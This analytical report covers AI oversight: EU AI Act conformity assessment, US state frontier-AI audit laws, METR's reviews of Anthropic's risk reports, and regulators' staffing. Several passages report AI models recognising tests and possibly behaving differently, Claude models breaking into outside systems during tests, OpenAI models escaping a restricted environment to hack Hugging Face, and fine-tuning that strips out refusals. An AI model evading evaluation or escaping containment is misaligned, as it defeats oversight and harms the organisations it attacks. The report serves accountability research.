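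A single examination also gives the authority only one chance to find a shared fault. Suppose a model has a fault that affects 500 products, and a thorough examination has a 90% chance of finding it. There is then a 10% chance that all 500 products stay faulty. If inspectors instead checked 50 of the products, with only a 10% chance of noticing the fault in each, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one check found it. That chance would be lower if the same thing hid the fault in every product, and somebody would still have to trace the fault to the model. Still, the extra chances to find a fault are a reason to keep some product checks even when shared faults are the main worry.

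### Which developers do the laws reach?

Several laws already put duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models:

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, or whose model the Commission designates | The Commission can evaluate the model |
| California | Those that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before | None required |
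| New York, from January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | None required |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more operations (basic arithmetic steps) than a set threshold. The provider must test such a model for risks, reduce them and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

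Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. It sets rules for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a compliance audit by a third party that the developer hires. Developers must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

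Few companies qualify. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the "narrow set" that the Illinois law covers. With the $500 million revenue threshold, each state's law probably covers about ten developers. The EU sets its compute threshold at a tenth of California's and has no revenue condition, so its rules should cover more, perhaps one or two dozen.

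Companies build products on many models that fall far below these thresholds. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters, would need about 980 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for the Qwen3 family. A hiring tool built on this model could be badly biased, and none of these laws would require an outsider to examine the model.

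The state laws also cover only a narrow range of harms. The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it regulates how developers build powerful systems, "not how businesses use them downstream", according to the law firm article *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. A developer could therefore pass its yearly audit with a model that consistently ranks women's applications too low.

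The Illinois audits might never begin if Congress overrides state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much of that law.

### What have outside examiners found?

The best public record concerns Anthropic, which has let METR review several of its reports on catastrophic risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and training.

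They called the report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These doubts matter for anyone hoping to rely on the verdict later, because models stop being too weak to do much harm as they improve.

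The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

An earlier review shows more clearly what a developer's own tests can miss. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed and suspected there was more. METR's confidence also rested partly on evidence from after release, because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

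Reviews have sometimes led to changes in the documents reviewed. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk low, this time for the models that existed in mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outside opinion is especially useful on this question because a developer has a commercial reason to decide that its models haven't crossed the threshold.

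Anthropic volunteered for these reviews, so they don't show what an examiner would find at a reluctant company. A pilot exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered more companies, assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. None of this work produced a miss rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous tendencies the reviewers overlooked. The work also focused on catastrophic risks, so a hospital or employer choosing a product can learn little from it.

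### How much access and independence do auditors need?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and look at the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Until then, a developer might well succeed in deceiving its auditors as PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland.

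Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access in October 2026. Six METR team members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

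The company can still decide what evidence the public sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a legitimate reason, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

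*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small to be one and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

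The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Staffing may improve, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and its criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that social ties have not silenced it. But an evaluator that a company can send away has less authority than a public inspector. A legal duty such as the Illinois audit partly solves this, because the developer can't stop having audits. It can still choose the auditor, and the pollution auditors in Gujarat show that this arrangement can work badly even with good formal rules. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

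Better access may also be of limited use while the questions are so vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to investigate for themselves and publish as much evidence as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

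### Why a sound model can end up in a faulty product

Even a perfect examination of a model would leave out what companies do with it. For example, a hiring tool's scores might follow a bell curve, with the same spread for men and women but an average 0.2 standard deviations lower for women. If an employer sets the cutoff so that half of the men get an interview, 42% of the women will too. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is then 0.84, above the 0.8 warning level. If another employer uses the same model and scores but sets the cutoff so that only 5% of the men get an interview, 3.3% of the women will, and the ratio falls to 0.65.

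Connecting a model to tools can matter just as much. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems happened during tests built by Anthropic's evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but according to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An examiner who tested the same models offline could have seen the same behaviour and recorded no harm.

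Some products built on the same model differ only in a setting. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have a switch that makes them reason step by step before they answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares unsafe answers from the same model with the switch on and off. It treats this as one of two ways safety can shift, the other being further training. A matching digital fingerprint would therefore prove that a product contains the approved model, but not that it behaves the same way.

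Many companies change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own examples. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) warns that routine fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain risk, since organisations can download a fine-tuned model from a public site and use it without repeating the original safety training. That paper's sample included models deliberately altered to stop them refusing, so it doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning does damage.

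Any damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety is also hard to measure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, which automated judges rate unreliably. Their conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe could change with the test questions and the judge, so two inspectors using different ones could disagree about the same model.

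The law places few requirements on these altered models. Under EU guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes around 4 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth as much.

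Developers' updates can make a finding overstate or understate a system's risk. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a comparison of AI agents, found that some newer versions were safer than older ones in the same family, but the improvement varied between families. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

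Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer also cannot correct every copy with one update, because nobody has to install it. Open models are not necessarily less safe on the day of release, and in the same comparison the open model GLM-5.1 came second only to Anthropic's Claude models. But a good result on that day does not apply to the altered copies people make later.

### Do tests of a model predict what it does in use?

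In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a model would misbehave once people were using it. They argue that most tests before release give limited evidence of this because the tests cover too little, don't resemble ordinary use and are easy to recognise as tests.

Their alternative starts with real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers keep the start of each conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. When compared with the model's actual behaviour after release, these forecasts were more accurate than forecasts from conversations chosen as likely to provoke bad behaviour. The advantage was substantial for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency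 had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Difficult test cases are useful for finding faults, but the study shows that they can be a poor guide to how often those faults occur. The reason is partly arithmetic:

failure rate in a product = sum over kinds of request of (share of requests × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 0.01% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests from people in severe distress. In a coding tool where one request in 10,000 comes from someone in distress, about 105 replies per million will be harmful. In a companion app where one request in 50 does, about 1,100 per million will be harmful. Someone testing only the model could not calculate both numbers without knowing what share of each product's requests comes from people in distress.

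Pan and colleagues' method avoids this problem by taking its mix of requests from real use, but a company launching a new kind of product has no earlier conversations to draw on. The study also compared a model before and after release, so it is only indirect evidence about products that other companies build. Those companies add their own instructions, data and tools, which probably makes prediction harder.

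Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In its March review, METR thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better during it, but an examiner can't easily rule that out. A pass might therefore not show how the product behaves in ordinary use, as happened with Volkswagen's diesels.

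Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 300 tests, the examiner has a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong, compared with 5% if the model recognised none of them. Inspectors of every product built on the model might then repeat the error by relying on the same clean result. Tests that look like ordinary use should help. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, models seemed to suspect they were being tested about as often as in real conversations.

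### How could regulators split the work?

Supporters of upstream examination can accept all of this and still defend a narrower version. A central body would look for faults that a model passes on to many products, while medical, employment and financial regulators would look for faults that arise from a particular use. Medical regulators would not need to repeat the central body's tests for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, and its examiners would not need to understand radiology.

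The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent illustrates how responsibility can be shared. Among the safeguards the EU suggests, a model developer can train the model to refuse, and a company running a product can add filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. The ban covers deployers only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

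For the split to work, though, the central body would also have to test models for ordinary faults that many products inherit, at least in the uses where those faults do most harm. METR's reviews and the Illinois audits concern catastrophes, and an inspector who examines one hiring tool may treat its bias as that employer's problem. If a general-purpose model marks down applicants with foreign names, the bias could therefore affect hundreds of tools without anyone being responsible for finding it.

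It would also have to give product inspectors more than a pass or fail:

| What the model's examiner passes on | What a product inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version, settings and tools tested | Check whether the product uses the same ones |
| Error rates by task, language and group of people, with the number of cases | See which parts of the product's use nobody has tested |
| Known faults, and safeguards that must stay switched on | Check that the company kept the safeguards |
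| Updates since the examination, and changes that cancel its findings | Decide when to test again |

Developers now pass on much of their information in model cards, short documents that accompany a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist with concrete entries instead of general disclaimers. It would require anyone who alters a model to state whether they repeated the safety tests afterwards and compared the results with the original model's, how many test cases they used, and whether a person or another model judged the answers. Even a "no" to the first item would help an inspector decide which of several hundred products to test first.

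The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. But it exempts free, open-source models that don't pose systemic risk, including many of the small models that others alter most freely. Product inspectors may also need details that a developer won't publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving some regulators the full audit report and the public a redacted one. A hospital regulator would find the full report more useful than a version without the most informative evidence.

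Product regulators also have to report problems to the model's examiners. If a medical regulator finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug, the examiners could test whether the error comes from the underlying model and warn other companies that use it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's customer list shows whom to warn. Nobody has a list like this for an open-weight model, so the examiners would need a register of which model each product uses.

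## How does the EU's AI Act divide scrutiny, and can its authorities keep up?

A model's examiner can share findings with product inspectors only if those inspectors are in place, and in the EU most of them will work for national authorities. By June 2026, ten months after the deadline, six of the 27 member states had not appointed any of the authorities the AI Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

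The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). It bans a few practices. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and their providers must complete a conformity assessment before sale. A third group has transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated images. The rest have almost no specific duties.

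### A hiring tool, a face-recognition system and a scan reader

A tool that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk under the Act, because employment is one of its listed sensitive areas. The provider assesses the tool alone. It checks its technical file against the Act's requirements, reviews its own quality system, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The Act has no notified-body procedure for this kind of tool, even if the provider wants one. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, point out that the provider does this assessment once and no outside assessor later checks whether it follows its own procedures.

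The rule is stricter for systems that pick faces out of a crowd. A provider may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must audit the provider's quality system, examine the technical file and carry out follow-up audits, which can include new tests.

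For now, the missing standards rule out self-assessment. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). If the remaining standards are not ready when the duties begin, and the Commission has issued no substitute, every provider of such a system will need a notified body.

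An AI system that reads medical scans goes through the medical device procedure instead. Where device law requires a notified body to assess a product, as it does for most software that informs a diagnosis, that body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment.

| | Hiring tool | Face recognition in a crowd | AI scan reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Employment is a listed area | Biometrics is a listed area | Device law already requires outside assessment |
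| Who assesses it before sale | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the standards | The device's notified body |
| Follow-up audits by an assessor | No | Yes, if a notified body did the first one | Yes |
| Duties begin | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a face-recognition system for police, immigration or asylum officials needs an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority does it instead of a notified body. In most countries this will probably be the data protection regulator. The authority has no clients to lose, but it will later have to police a system it approved itself, much like the Swedish agency that tests cars it has approved.

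A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in its original file don't count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way.

### How a system leaves the high-risk tier

A provider can take a system in a listed area out of the high-risk tier by concluding that it poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) of the Act allows this if, for instance, the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or does preparatory work for a decision without materially influencing it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal traits stays high-risk.

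The provider makes this judgement itself, and nobody has to read its written assessment before the system is sold. Suppose, as a borderline case, that a tool condenses each CV into three sentences for a recruiter who reads 200 summaries in an afternoon. The provider could say that the tool only prepares material. But if a summary leaves out the reason for a two-year career break, the recruiter may reject someone they would have kept after reading the full CV.

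AI in a regulated product can avoid the high-risk category in a different way. It counts as high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this rule because it ignores any risk that the AI adds. Legislators mostly wrote the product laws before anyone expected AI in these products, so a product that was harmless without AI keeps its low classification when a maker puts AI in charge of a safety function. The Act's own preamble says that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

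The most worrying example from Jacobs and colleagues is custom-made medical devices. Most of these need no outside assessment, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. Software made for one patient can therefore avoid both review by a notified body and the Act's high-risk requirements, even if its bad advice could kill that patient. They think legislators probably did not intend this, and they want it corrected urgently. The July 2026 amendments did not change the underlying rule.

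Some product laws partly fill the gap. The EU's machinery regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning components that perform safety functions and can change their own behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues call this a workaround, because it doesn't cover AI whose behaviour is fixed when it is sold, and most other product laws have no similar requirement.

Since 2020, the Commission has aimed to spare makers a double assessment. Without a combined procedure, the maker of a scan reader might have to show the same procedures to two assessors and could get contradictory instructions. That is a good reason to merge two assessments but a much weaker one to exempt a product that nobody assesses, since there is no first assessment to duplicate. The Commission could keep the combined procedure and still add a separate test of whether AI has made a product more dangerous.

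### What share of systems is high-risk?

To calculate compliance costs, the Commission assumed in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, assessed 106 AI systems used in business and judged 18% high-risk and 42% not. It could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

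The institute picked its examples to cover different business functions, so its figures do not describe the whole market. Both estimates also predate the 2026 amendments and the final text of the Act, which includes an exemption for systems without significant risk. Still, if specialists with time to study the rules could not classify 40% of the examples, many providers will struggle too.

### What changed in July 2026?

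The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, originally due in August 2026, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay matters more than its length suggests, because the exemption for older systems covers whole designs. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A company could sell its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to hundreds more in 2028. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but the provider is the first to decide whether an update is significant enough to end it.

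The definition of a safety component is also narrower. It no longer covers software used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless a failure would endanger people. In a lift, the definition would normally exclude an AI system that shortens waiting times but include one that detects a person in the doorway. The exception for dangerous failures limits how much software the change excludes, but the maker will usually be the one who works out what happens when the software fails.

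Machinery is no longer covered by the combined procedure. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. It can also remove individual AI Act duties for other products where the laws covering those products give equal protection.

The final amendments to the Act require assessors both to examine an AI product and to audit its maker's quality system. The original Act let some assessors skip the audit, which Jacobs and colleagues criticized as inadequate for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. The Commission's first draft of the amendments would have let some assessors audit the quality system without examining the product.

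#### Temporary powers for existing notified bodies

Notified bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts and similar products can now also assess the AI in them, if an authority has confirmed that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the AI duties for those products begin. Early applicants could benefit, but the power will not relieve a shortage of assessors in August 2028 unless authorities have processed the applications by then. However, the article sets a deadline only for applying, so a body still waiting for a decision may have grounds to continue assessing.

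#### More work for the AI Office

Besides general-purpose models, the AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise AI in several sensitive fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, and systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

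Two similar hiring tools can therefore have different supervisors. If Google sold a hiring tool built on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise Google, while national authorities would supervise the employers using the tool. If a small Spanish company built the same tool on Gemini, the Spanish authorities rather than the AI Office would supervise that company. An authority that suspects a problem with a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

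The amendments also change who chooses the assessor for very few systems, mainly biometric ones from companies that also develop general-purpose models. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the body directly, but the body acts for the Commission, which can withdraw the task at once if the work is poor. This resembles one part of the reform in Gujarat, where plants could no longer pick their own pollution auditors.

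### Are there 41 market surveillance authorities or 2,000?

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 41 market surveillance authorities in a database covering the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. An article by the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, gives a figure almost 50 times as high.

Cabas Arráiz counted bodies that governments had named for the AI Act, searching mostly in national laws and decrees. CMS counted the authorities on the Commission's lists for all kinds of regulated goods, reasoning that each will have to deal with AI in its own products. Those lists cover 38 product categories, so 2,000 authorities is about two per category per country. They include a Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, and categories such as textile labelling and tobacco, where high-risk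 AI must be rare.

The count of 41 is probably too low. Ireland alone has designated 15 authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, which would leave 26 for the other 29 countries. A Dutch draft law names ten, but Cabas Arráiz lists the Netherlands among the countries with one central body. If large countries divide the work as Ireland has, the number of authorities that regularly handle AI cases will probably be in the low hundreds.

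A count of authorities also shows little about capacity, since one office with 50 specialists could do more than 50 offices with a single part-time official each. The dates of appointment are more informative:

| When | What governments had done |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Deadline to appoint authorities. A week earlier most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* |
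| March 2026 | Eight of 27 states had a contact point on the Commission's list |
| June 2026 | Nine states had appointed both required types of authority, 12 had a draft law, an announcement or one appointment, and six had appointed none |

Even the count of eight contact points overstated progress, because the European Commission marked three of them as awaiting a final national decision. Germany's upper house has since cleared the law that concentrates supervision in the Federal Network Agency, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The association urged the government to build up the new authority quickly.

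Notified bodies for AI are at an even earlier stage. DEKRA, a testing company, describes itself as the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. BSI (2026), another assessor, announced a temporary accreditation in March. The Dutch accreditation council granted both accreditations. A national authority must still designate each body before it can issue certificates under the Act. In June 2026 the Netherlands was still drafting the law that would name its designating authorities.

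Germany intends to avoid some of this delay by using the authorities that already designate assessors for radio equipment, medical devices and other goods, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that late appointments by some governments could hold up AI-enabled medical devices. The amendments allow a body to apply once under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for it.

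### How many people does the AI Office have?

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they cover different parts of it. The whole office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which quotes a reply to a member of the European Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the AI safety unit at a different date. The figure of 71 from August 2026 also includes the compliance unit.

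Critics say the EU AI Office has far too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, about four times as many as the safety unit has now. That recommendation predates the final amendments, which gave the office many more systems to supervise. The office has also been short of money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it had €46.5 million in 2025, less than half of the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with, even though the British institute tests models and doesn't enforce a law.

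The amendments require the Commission to give the office adequate resources, but do not specify how much or change the budget procedure. They ease the strain somewhat by letting the office hire outside experts, ask national authorities to carry out inspections for it, and recover its costs from companies it finds in breach.

More staff would not settle doubts about the office's legal powers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that it was unclear whether the office could take any enforcement action, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

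### One country's workload

Ireland is a useful case because it is known to have 15 authorities, though it has no published count of AI inspectors or AI systems. Suppose each authority has two full-time AI inspectors and 10,000 AI systems are on the Irish market. If an examination takes one inspector ten of the year's 220 working days, the 30 inspectors could examine 660 of those systems a year.

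| What the inspectors have to cover | Number | Per inspector | Years to examine each once |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, if the share is 5% | 500 | 17 | 0.8 |
| High-risk systems, if the share is 15% | 1,500 | 50 | 2.3 |
| High-risk systems, if the share is 58% | 5,800 | 193 | 8.8 |
| Each employer's or hospital's use, at 15% and 20 users per system | 30,000 | 1,000 | 45 |

By the Commission's estimates, even a small staff could probably examine the designs of AI systems, but not every place where people use them. That gap matters because many faults in hiring tools come from an employer's settings.

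The work could also be spread unevenly across authorities, which the averages don't show. If 400 of the 1,500 systems in the second row were hiring tools and belonged to one authority, its two inspectors would need about nine years to see each system once. Two inspectors at an authority with 20 systems would finish in less than six months. Ireland planned a central AI office to coordinate its authorities, and lending inspectors between them might help more than hiring a few more at each.

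Checking providers' claims that their systems are not high-risk would take much less time. If reading one written assessment takes a day, an inspector could read 100 randomly chosen ones in under half a year. If all 100 were sound, probably no more than about 3% of all such claims would be wrong. The inspector would sometimes have to look at the product too, since a provider can describe a system inaccurately.

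### Does the Act rely too much on self-assessment?

The Act prescribes self-certification for hiring tools and most other listed uses. Critics have a strong case against this for hiring tools, which meet few of the conditions that make self-certification reliable. Jacobs and colleagues add that AI can become more biased over time through feedback from its own results, which a single check before sale would miss.

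Even if self-assessment is unreliable, defenders of the Act can argue that the EU doesn't yet have enough outside assessors to replace it. Suppose 10,000 systems across the EU now fall under self-assessment, and an outside assessment of each would take 30 working days. Completing them in one year would require almost 1,400 qualified assessors, about ten times the AI Office's entire staff. A shortage of assessors like the one that followed the EU's medical device reform could lead to another postponement, during which nobody would have to assess the systems at all. Industry already finds the rules heavy. At a conference of regulatory specialists in Barcelona, a panel called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

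The capacity argument is convincing for 2027, but it justifies phasing in outside assessment rather than ruling it out. Outside assessment also might not catch much more if providers chose and paid their assessors, as they do in most of the EU system. The Commission's new power to choose the notified body for some biometric systems is more promising. Extending that power to the riskiest hiring and credit tools would require far fewer assessors than covering every listed use.

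Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission move the self-assessed uses to notified bodies without a new law, provided it considers how well self-assessment has worked and whether the bodies have enough capacity. Registers will eventually show the bodies' capacity. To learn how well self-assessment works, national authorities would have to re-examine a random sample of self-assessed systems, but the Act does not require them to.
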